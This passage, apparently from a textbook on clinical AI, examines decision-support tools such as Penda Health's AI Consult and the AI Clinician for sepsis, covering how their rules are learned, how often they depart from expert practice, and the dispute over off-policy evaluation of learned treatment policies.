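Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI later, after a clinician has written something down. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied its tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

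Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. An earlier version ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda also adjusted the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, remained a reason for one, but Penda became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because they were setting off too many pop-ups.

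For the trial, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The analysis covered 20,589 visits handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits handled by 49 clinicians without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

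The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians also judged written notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

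The alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software also ran for clinicians without the tool, without showing them anything, so Penda could compare the two groups. In the first month, the share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. It fell substantially after Penda coached them and told each one their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates.

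Korom and colleagues describe the tool as preserving clinicians' autonomy, and a clinician can overrule any alert. But a clinician who knows that managers count unresolved alerts is under more pressure than the pop-up alone would create, so a map of this decision should include the managers as well as the software.

The AI comments at several points in a visit, sometimes before the clinician has reached a diagnosis or chosen a treatment. Each alert responds to something the clinician has already written, so the software's log records what the notes contained before it. Those notes may not reflect an unaided decision, because alerts from earlier in the same visit may have influenced them. The share of visits in the AI group with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, as clinicians learned to avoid these alerts. By the end, even what clinicians wrote before the first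 alert of a visit partly reflected alerts from earlier visits.

### When automation selects the action

The boundary between analysing information and selecting an action may matter for safety. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments on how people work with automation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or reached a later stage.

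The results came in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

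Six of the experiments compared a system that only helped with information against one that also helped to select actions. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The suggested explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, and so can take over more easily.

The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. At most three of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and a rank correlation shows how consistently performance fell, not how far. The experiments also defined a breakdown as the complete loss of the automation, which covers the dose adviser going offline but not staying on screen and recommending the wrong dose.

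Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In those four, the correlation between automation and routine performance was +1 in one experiment, zero in two and −0.82 in the other. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship.

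The two critics then ran their own test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Expert operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with four levels of help from software that guided them through procedures. The results did not support the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve failed to close but the support software kept working, and more help from working software could easily make a stuck valve easier to handle. The study also did not measure routine performance, and its measure of awareness covered which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, but Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect applies to real, complex workplaces remains an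 open question.

Each side makes a persuasive criticism of the other's evidence: the meta-analysis included few professionals, and the nuclear study never took the support software away. The evidence is still enough to justify a precaution with the dose adviser, which goes as far as selecting actions. The hospital could have doctors who have used the adviser for several months work through simulated sepsis cases without it, before an outage forces them to treat real patients that way.

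## Tracing the system's rule to expert labels, outcomes or rewards

A map of the decision shows where the dose adviser contributes, but not why the software recommends one dose over another. That depends on how its designer arrived at the rule. In machine learning, the designer supplies examples and a measure of success, and a program adjusts the rule to score as well as possible on that measure. Two tools that look identical on the ward can therefore follow very different rules.

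### Matching labels and collecting rewards

Supervised learning looks for the rule whose answers are closest, on average, to the labels. In symbols, it searches for the rule *f* with the smallest value of

(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

For the scan reader, *n* is the number of past scans, *x*₁ is the first scan, *y*₁ is the radiologist's label for it, and *f*(*x*₁) is the rule's output. The loss, *L*, grows as the output gets further from the label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the rule assigns to the label. If the label is "stroke", the loss is 0.22 when the rule assigns stroke a probability of 80% and 1.61 when it assigns 20%.

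This formula does not include whether the patient really had a stroke. If a radiologist mislabelled a scan, a rule that outputs the same wrong label gets a lower loss on that scan than a rule that outputs the correct one.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest value of

E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ]

Here *r*₁ is the reward after the first action, *n* is now the number of actions, and E is the average over everything that could happen to patients if doctors followed π. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that determines the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1 and the dose adviser's single reward for survival, the expression is the patient's chance of survival.

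This formula does not use any doctor's dose as the correct answer. The review *Applications of machine learning and deep learning in musculoskeletal medicine* describes the contrast similarly: the training data indicate whether an action was right or wrong, without showing the proper output. The dose adviser's designer supplied even less, only one number per patient, so the training has to work out which of many doses raised or lowered that number.

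A small invented example shows how far apart the two objectives can lead. Suppose the records contain 100 patients in nearly the same condition.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| More fluid | 70 | 42 (60%) |
| Less fluid and an earlier vasopressor | 30 | 21 (70%) |

A supervised model that used the doctors' choices as labels would learn that "more fluid" is the usual answer and recommend it. A program that used the same records to maximise survival would recommend less fluid. That recommendation could still be wrong, because doctors may have given less fluid to patients who were less ill to begin with.

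The choice of reward matters as much as the choice of method. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a steroid adviser for sepsis whose goal, "determined by the reward signal", was to minimise deaths. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a scheme that gives a reward when the patient's condition improves and a penalty when it worsens or stays the same. Festor and colleagues explain that these aims could conflict, because a large volume of fluid may improve the heart's output for a while but raise the risk of kidney failure later. A dose adviser rewarded for short-term improvement might therefore recommend fluid that one rewarded for survival might not.

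### Written rules, outcome labels and instructions in words

The dosing chart involves no training, so the committee that wrote its table can explain every dose it displays.

Outcome labels use the same supervised formula, but *y*₁ is now something that happened. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* mentions two models that forecast such events. One predicted a patient's heart and breathing crisis 90 minutes ahead, and the other the onset of sepsis 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognised it. The designer of the scan reader could also have used outcome labels, by labelling each past scan with the diagnosis doctors confirmed a week later.

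Language models are harder to classify. The supervised formula covers their training on text, with the next word as the label *y*₁, but later refinement uses rewards, and the user then adds a goal in words. Chan and colleagues give the example of doing a literature review to show how much such a goal can leave open. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

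A doctor might ask a general-purpose language model to "recommend the dose most likely to keep this patient alive". This request resembles the dose adviser's reward, which trained the adviser to favour doses associated with survival in past records. But the language model's answer draws on what people have written about sepsis and on which answers earned high ratings. Patient survival did not directly affect the model's training unless its designer added patient records and a survival reward.

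### Building the AI Clinician

The dose adviser is based on the AI Clinician, which took many human choices to build. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe a system that learned from doctors' past treatment decisions, most of which the researchers considered suboptimal. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital in Boston, with 80% for training and the rest for choosing among 500 versions of the model. They tested the system on a second database of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals.

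The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They left out patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patients alive and the software could have learned misleading doses from those records.

The records' 48 variables can combine in far too many ways for a program to learn about each combination separately, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records, to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. They added one state for death and one for discharge. For the actions, they divided the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step into five bands each, with the lowest band meaning no drug. This gave 25 possible treatments.

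The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. If *p* is the chance of survival, the average reward without discounting is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This rises with *p*, so it ranks policies in the same order as the dose adviser's reward of 1 or 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so an outcome 18 steps (72 hours) away counts about 83% as much as an immediate one.

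Next they counted how often each treatment in each state had led to each other state. From these counts, a program can calculate the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the sum, over every possible next state *s*′, of *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the share of patients who moved to *s*′ after that treatment, *R*(*s*′) is the reward on arrival, and *V*(*s*′) is the average reward still to come from there. For example, suppose 80 of 100 patients survive to discharge after treatment A and 20 die. A is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. After treatment B, 10 die and 90 move to a state with a value of 80, so B is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 80 − 0.1 × 100, or about 61. The program would choose B, even though none of those 90 patients has recovered yet.

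The program began with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, and switched to the best treatment in each state. It then repeated the process with the new policy until the policy stopped changing.

The program could not choose freely, however, because the researchers excluded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the training records. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain that this limited the program to picking the best of the treatments doctors already gave fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and less often, but still sometimes, in the other 237.

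In their reply, the researchers also defend using survival as the reward. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between different blood pressure targets, and some treatments that improved short-term measurements had worsened survival. The four-hour step was a compromise between having enough data and following sudden changes in a patient. The researchers also say that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

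### Does learning from rewards make an adviser autonomous?

Festor and colleagues, several of whom built the AI Clinician, argue that a reinforcement learner is autonomous in their specification sense. A supervised model in medicine learns to reproduce what people do, but doctors treating sepsis pursue several aims that can conflict. A reinforcement learner instead looks for a better strategy, guided only by the outcome its designer chose to reward. They add that a clinical system need not control the treatment directly to be autonomous, so on this argument the dose adviser is autonomous even though a doctor approves every dose.

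The difference is real, because a doctor who sees an unusual dose on the dose adviser's screen may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or an improvement.

"Autonomous even as an adviser" means that nobody specified the system's advice, not that the software can act on it. On the same paper's scale of autonomy, which is mainly about operational independence, a system that only suggests decisions is at the lowest level that involves any AI, and the doctor bears the responsibility.

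The term "precisely defined" also needs care, because people specified something exactly for both tools, but not the same thing. A reward of +100 or −100 specifies the goal very precisely, but not how to reach it. The radiologists' labels are also precise, but they don't specify which features of an image indicate a stroke.

### Supervised models that depart from their experts

The claim that supervised models reproduce human answers holds best when experts supply the labels. The University of York's project page *Safety of the AI clinician* says that approved medical AI mainly replicates predictive tasks that people usually perform, such as classifying skin lesions and predicting kidney failure. A dermatologist can label a skin lesion, but a model that predicts kidney failure can be trained on whether patients' kidneys actually failed, so it can be right even when every doctor on the ward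 disagrees with it.

Such a model needs little change to recommend treatments as the dose adviser does, so the argument can't easily be defended by saying that the model only forecasts. A designer could use outcome labels to train a model that estimates survival from a patient's measurements and a proposed treatment, then have the software display the treatment with the highest estimate. In the example of 100 patients, it would recommend less fluid, as the reward-based program did. For a single decision, the two methods have the same goal, because reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards and there is only one reward to count. Reinforcement learning is still better suited to a series of doses.

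When a designer pools expert labels, the result can also differ from every individual expert's labels. In *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, the reference value for each child's X-ray was the average of three physicians' estimates. If they estimated 10.0, 10.5 and 11.6 years, the reference would be 10.7, which none of them chose. The same can happen with yes-or-no answers. If three radiologists each misread one scan, and each misread a different one, the majority answer would be correct for every scan, but no radiologist would have given that full set of answers.

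| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | No stroke | No stroke | Stroke |
| Radiologist B | Stroke | Stroke | Stroke |
| Radiologist C | Stroke | No stroke | No stroke |
| Majority | Stroke | No stroke | Stroke |

The majority is right about all three scans, and each radiologist is right about two. More generally, if three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

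In chess, models trained only to imitate human players have sometimes outplayed them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the next move in human games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but only when they nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability, which works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that a model cannot beat the best of its players if it picks moves in the same proportions as they did. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

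In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues created simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The researchers made the experts' errors independent, but they note that real people often share misconceptions. They also describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts. It can do better if people write mostly about what they know best, and it may combine facts that no single expert knew all of.

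These results show that a supervised model trained to imitate people can give better answers than any of them. But the results come from chess moves and fictional facts, and they may not carry over to brain scans, where radiologists who learned from the same teachers probably make many of the same mistakes.

The scan reader's cut-off has a similar effect. Suppose radiologists would label 12% of scans of a certain kind "stroke", and the scan reader has learned to estimate 12% for them. A cut-off of 50% leaves these scans unflagged, in line with the majority of radiologists, while a cut-off of 10% flags them even though most radiologists would clear them. The hospital can therefore make the tool depart from its experts by changing one setting, without retraining it.

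### Mixed methods and separate controls

The learning method is also weak evidence of who is present when the system runs. A hospital could let the scan reader, which was trained on radiologists' labels, clear scans without a doctor looking at them, as some eye-screening systems already do.

Porter and colleagues describe a telephone assistant called CLARA that shows how separate the two questions are. Its first version phones patients after routine surgery, follows a script, and uses a learned classifier to sort what they say. On INSYTE's scales from 0 to 5, it gets 1 for underspecification but 4 for independence from intervention, because no clinician takes part in the call. A clinician still chooses whom it phones and follows up the patients it flags. Porter and colleagues also rate two car components. Emergency braking, which relies mostly on written rules, gets 1 for underspecification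 and 3 for independence from intervention. A system for busy junctions, which relies on learned policies, gets 3 and 1, so the more loosely specified of these two systems needs more human help.

Systems other than language models also combine methods. *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* combines supervision and rewards in one method for intensive care.

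Human rules can also enter through the reward. According to the University of York, researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty each time it broke a safety rule written by intensive-care experts. The new version did better than the original in the safety scenarios they tested. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour instead of having the designer write one. They built the reward partly from the main indicators in existing treatment guidelines, so experts' practice shapes the system's goal.

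A predictive system can also have effects its designer did not intend. Chan and colleagues cite research on simple predictive algorithms that can change users' interests instead of predicting them better. Such a system could accurately be called "supervised", but a buyer could not tell from that label that it might have this effect.

So the label "supervised" or "reinforcement learning" is a poor substitute for a description of the training signal. A good description includes who or what supplied the correct answers or rewards, which outputs the designer ruled out, and which settings the hospital can change afterwards. From this a hospital can work out that it should test the scan reader against radiologists' readings and the dose adviser against patients' survival. It has to find out separately how often the system will disagree with doctors, whether it will be right when it does, and how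 much supervision and influence it will have, because the training signal does not determine these.

### INSYTE's six levels

Porter and colleagues define a six-level scale of underspecification. In this table, the placements of CLARA's four versions are theirs, while those of the three hospital tools were made by applying their wording of the levels.

| Level | Source of the system's requirements | Examples |
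|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules that people wrote in full | Dosing chart |
| 1 | Mostly written rules, typically over two thirds, with the rest from data or finely graded rewards | CLARA 1 |
| 2 | Some written rules, typically under one third, with the rest from data or finely graded rewards | CLARA 2 |
| 3 | Mostly labelled data, or trial and error in a fully specified environment or with frequent human feedback | Scan reader, CLARA 3 |
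| 4 | Mostly unlabelled data, or trial and error in a partly specified environment or with infrequent human feedback | Dose adviser, CLARA 4 |
| 5 | Mostly high-level objectives, perhaps with some learning but no human feedback | None of these |

The scan reader fits level 3 easily because radiologists labelled all its training scans. Level 4 is the better choice for the dose adviser, though this is more open to argument. A model like the AI Clinician lists every state and transition, but the list describes the records rather than the patients, and Festor and colleagues stress that healthcare data never show the whole environment. The reward also arrives only once per patient. An engineer could still argue for level 3 by treating the list as a fully specified environment, so the hospital should write down its reasons for choosing level 4.

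The scale is unclear in places. A system with half its requirements in written rules does not clearly fit level 1 or level 2, and it is unclear how anyone would count requirements. The CLARA examples are also puzzling. CLARA 2 is a single language model with a prompt and minimal rules. Porter and colleagues say that most of its conversation comes from unlabelled data, which sounds like level 4, but they give it level 2. They give CLARA 3, which adds a backbone of explicit rules, level 3, although more rules should mean less underspecification.

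Porter and colleagues had 16 people try out INSYTE, mainly to find out whether it was usable and useful. A hospital that wants to rely on a level could ask two people to assign it separately and compare their reasons. It should also treat the levels only as a ranking. The dose adviser is less tightly specified than the scan reader, but the step from level 3 to level 4 is not a fixed amount that can be added to other scores.

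### Measuring departures from experts

Underspecification describes how a rule came about. The departure rate measures how often the rule's output differs from what an expert would do:

departure rate = cases in which the output differs from the expert's own choice ÷ all cases

Calculating it requires the treating doctor to record a choice before seeing the software's output. A second expert then works through the same cases with the same information, without seeing the doctor's choice or the software's. The following results for one month at the hospital are invented.

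| | Scan reader | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| System differs from the treating expert | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Two experts differ from each other | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |
| Difference between the rates | −1 percentage point | +15 percentage points |

The dose adviser departs from expert practice ten times as often as the scan reader (first row), but doctors also seldom agree with each other on sepsis doses. A second doctor would have differed from the first in more than half the cases (second row). The scan reader disagrees with the treating expert about as often as another expert would. The dose adviser disagrees 15 percentage points more often than a second doctor would, and this difference is the best sign that it has learned something other than ordinary practice, whether good or bad.

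Chance affects these figures too. If all the cases were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points for the scan reader and 4.2 for the dose adviser. The scan reader's lead of one point is within that margin, so it could be due to chance. The dose adviser's margin should be wider, because its cases are four-hour windows and many come from the same patient. If patients stay for three days on average, 1,000 windows come from only about 56 people.

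Researchers make similar comparisons with real systems. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* tested a model that looks for rectal cancer spreading into nearby blood vessels. Its agreement with senior radiologists was not significantly different from the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists. *Utilizing a domain-specific large language model for LI-RADS v2018 categorization* tested a language model that sorts liver findings by how likely they are to be cancer. The task was hard for people too, as all five radiologists agreed on only 84 of 120 findings. But the model matched the radiologists' consensus in 62.4% of cases, while two individual radiologists matched it in 86.3% and 89.7%.

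A departure rate also depends on how common each answer is. Of the 1,000 scans, 50 show a stroke. A program that never flagged anything would differ from a perfect expert in only 50 cases, which is 5%, and so would seem closer to expert practice than the scan reader. Cohen's kappa, the statistic in the rectal cancer study, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

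The program that never flags anything agrees with the expert 95% of the time, but chance alone would produce the same agreement, so its kappa is 0. Correcting for chance also helps with doses, because two people choosing at random among 25 equally likely treatments would differ 96% of the time, compared with 50% for two equally likely answers. This is another reason not to compare 70% directly with 7%.

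For doses, the size of a difference also matters. A simple count treats a gap of 50 millilitres of fluid the same as a gap of a litre if the two doses fall into different bands in both cases. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, uses an index that avoids this problem. The index measures whether switching from one method to another adds more variation than already exists within one method. The bone age study applies a version of it to AI and human readers. A hospital could check in the same way whether replacing a second doctor's dose with the dose adviser's makes typical gaps larger.

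The direction of the differences can be just as informative. In the test records for the AI Clinician, doctors had given a vasopressor dose close to its recommendation about 58% of the time and a close fluid dose about 36% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, they had given less than it recommended in three quarters of cases. These differences were therefore largely systematic, and a doctor can discuss a tendency to recommend more vasopressor much more easily than hundreds of separate disagreements. But the records contain only one set of doses per patient, so they cannot show how often a second doctor would have differed.

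A disagreement between an AI and a reader doesn't show which of them was right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, checked who had the correct answer when they disagreed. The AI was right in 174 of its 319 disagreements with consultants and in 560 of its 838 disagreements with junior residents. A hospital that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have been wrong more than half the time in both groups.

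Agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose small strokes at the back of the brain are easy to miss, and the radiologists who labelled the training scans usually wrote "no stroke" for them. The scan reader would learn to clear such scans, and the treating doctor and the second expert would probably clear them too. These cases would count as agreement, so the departure rate would stay low while patients with strokes went untreated. More labels from the same kind of radiologist would not help, because a majority vote removes only the mistakes that people do not share. To find these errors, the hospital would have to check a sample of the agreed scans against something other than a radiologist's reading of the same image, such as a later MRI scan or the diagnosis at discharge.

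## Testing advice that departs from expert practice

The hospital can't tell from the dose adviser's 70% departure rate whether patients would have done better on the software's doses. Scoring the software by its agreement with doctors could also rank a worse program above a better one. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment in 600 of 1,000 cases. A program that copied them exactly would score 100% for agreement but be wrong 400 times. A program that was right in the same 600 cases and in 200 others would agree with the doctors at most 80% of the time.

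When the scan reader and a radiologist disagree, a later MRI scan can often show which was right. No comparable check exists for a disagreement about a dose, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees what a different dose would have done.

This is part of why Festor and colleagues consider safety evidence harder to collect for a reinforcement learner than for a typical supervised tool. Sepsis has no agreed best treatment, it would be unethical to try out doses on patients to see what happens, and no simulator imitates the human body closely enough to stand in for patients.

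The effects of a dose also appear at different times. Fluid can change blood pressure at once, kidney function hours or days later, and survival weeks later, after many other decisions. The records are also confounded, meaning some factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who die more often, so a naive reading could make a helpful drug look deadly.

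### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under one policy to estimate what would have happened under another. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate for *N* patients as

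(1/*N*) × [*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ], with *n* = *N*

*R*₁ is the first patient's total reward and *w*₁ is that patient's weight. For a patient with *T* treatment steps, the weight is

*w* = [π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) ÷ μ(*a*₁ | *s*₁)] × … × [π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ÷ μ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)], with *t* = *T*

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*, and μ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that doctors chose it. If the new policy recommends only one treatment in each state, π is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero.

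The earlier example of 100 similar patients shows importance sampling in its simplest form. Doctors gave less fluid to 30 of them, of whom 21 survived. To evaluate the policy "always give less fluid", each of those 30 patients gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33, and the other 70 get zero. With a reward of 1 for survival, the estimate is 21 × 3.33 ÷ 100, or 70%. This is correct only if the 30 patients were as ill as the other 70. Importance sampling can adjust for differences in patients' recorded states, but not for something a doctor noticed and did not record.

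Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. This is called weighted importance sampling, and it introduces some bias but gives much steadier estimates. When Gottesman and colleagues tried unweighted methods on sepsis records, some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

### How many patients the estimate depends on

A database of 20,000 patients can provide very little information about a policy that doctors seldom followed. The effective sample size measures this:

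effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of patients. If instead four patients have weights of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 12 and the sum of the squares is 101.5, so the effective sample size is 12² ÷ 101.5, or about 1.4. The first patient supplies 83% of the total weight, so whether the policy looks excellent or terrible depends largely on whether that patient lived.

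Long treatments make the problem much worse. If doctors match the policy 30% of the time at each of ten independent steps, the chance of matching at every step is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0000059. Among 20,000 patients, the expected number whose treatment matches throughout is 0.12, so there would probably be none.

In practice, the steps are not independent, and the patients whose treatment matches the policy at every step tend to be unusual. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy for treating sepsis and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always giving the doctors' most common treatment left only 167 patients with a weight above zero. The formula above would give even lower numbers whenever the remaining weights were unequal.

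One remedy is to evaluate a policy that spreads its recommendations over several reasonable treatments, so that more patients keep some weight. Another is to limit large weights. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a newer system for sepsis treatment, caps each step's ratio at 10. In the four-patient example, a cap of 2 would raise the effective sample size from 1.4 to 2.9. Capping makes the estimate steadier, but the result is no longer an estimate for the exact policy, because the capped patient counts for less than the policy requires.

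### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the AI Clinician with doctors in their second database. The median estimate was 84.5 for the software's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Ignoring discounting, a policy's value is 200*p* − 100, where *p* is the probability of survival, so 84.5 corresponds to about 92% survival. Since 16.4% of those patients died in hospital, the estimate implies that following the software would roughly halve deaths. An effect that large from changing the doses of two familiar drugs would be extraordinary, which is a good reason to examine the method closely.

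In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 models. Gottesman and colleagues had already seen the same result in their own experiments. They explained that scoring such a policy gives zero weight to every patient who received a drug, which leaves only patients healthy enough to need none.

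In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but denied that it accounted for the AI Clinician's score. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so untreated patients can't explain its high score. The doctors' policy was also closer to giving no drugs, yet it scored lowest. This answers the specific charge fairly but doesn't rule out other kinds of selection. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) re-examined the AI Clinician's policy by grouping patients around typical cases. For one relatively healthy group, the AI Clinician recommended more fluid than doctors usually gave, so the few patients who had received that much got very high weights. For two other groups, it recommended a combination of moderate fluid and low-dose vasopressor that the doctors never used.

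Jeter and colleagues also argued that the AI Clinician is not evaluated on hard cases. If a very sick patient dies after treatment that the software would not have recommended, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the software's score. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the same is true when the doctor was wrong and the software was right. Wherever the two differ, they wrote, "little inference can be drawn". They are right, but this is a major concession, because the software was built for the cases in which it differs from doctors.

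Other criticisms were weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment. But their version used hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the example is weak evidence about the original policy. Komorowski and colleagues added that the patient was probably unusual, since the patient's doctors had also tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours.

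The underlying worry is harder to dismiss. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so a program can wrongly rate a treatment that almost nobody has tried as better.

The four-hour steps attracted criticism too. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure could collapse and then recover after a doctor gave a vasopressor. The summary might then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Seven years later, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, observed that most studies had kept the four-hour step and nobody had explored how much it mattered in practice.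 They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours.

The original paper's second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones. A plot of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses forms a U with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. This is probably because sicker patients receive the largest doses, which are far from almost any recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their plot. It averaged the differences for each patient, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

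The recommendations themselves may depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier to retrain the model several times and report how often the recommended dose changes.

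Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for prospective testing, which means testing on new patients during their treatment. They reported that their model of how patients move between states gave a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model describes treatment by doctors well, but not that it predicts results under a policy doctors did not follow.

### Checking for dangerous recommendations

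Experts who cannot agree on the best dose may still agree that some doses are plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used such agreement to test the AI Clinician without first estimating how many patients it would save. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and the literature, covering too little and too much of each drug, and turned each hazard into a scenario they could look for in the records. In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, also in mmHg, is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough sign of how much fluid the patient has.

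| Hazard | Patients at risk | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | The highest dose band | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low blood pressure and probable lack of fluid | Blood pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
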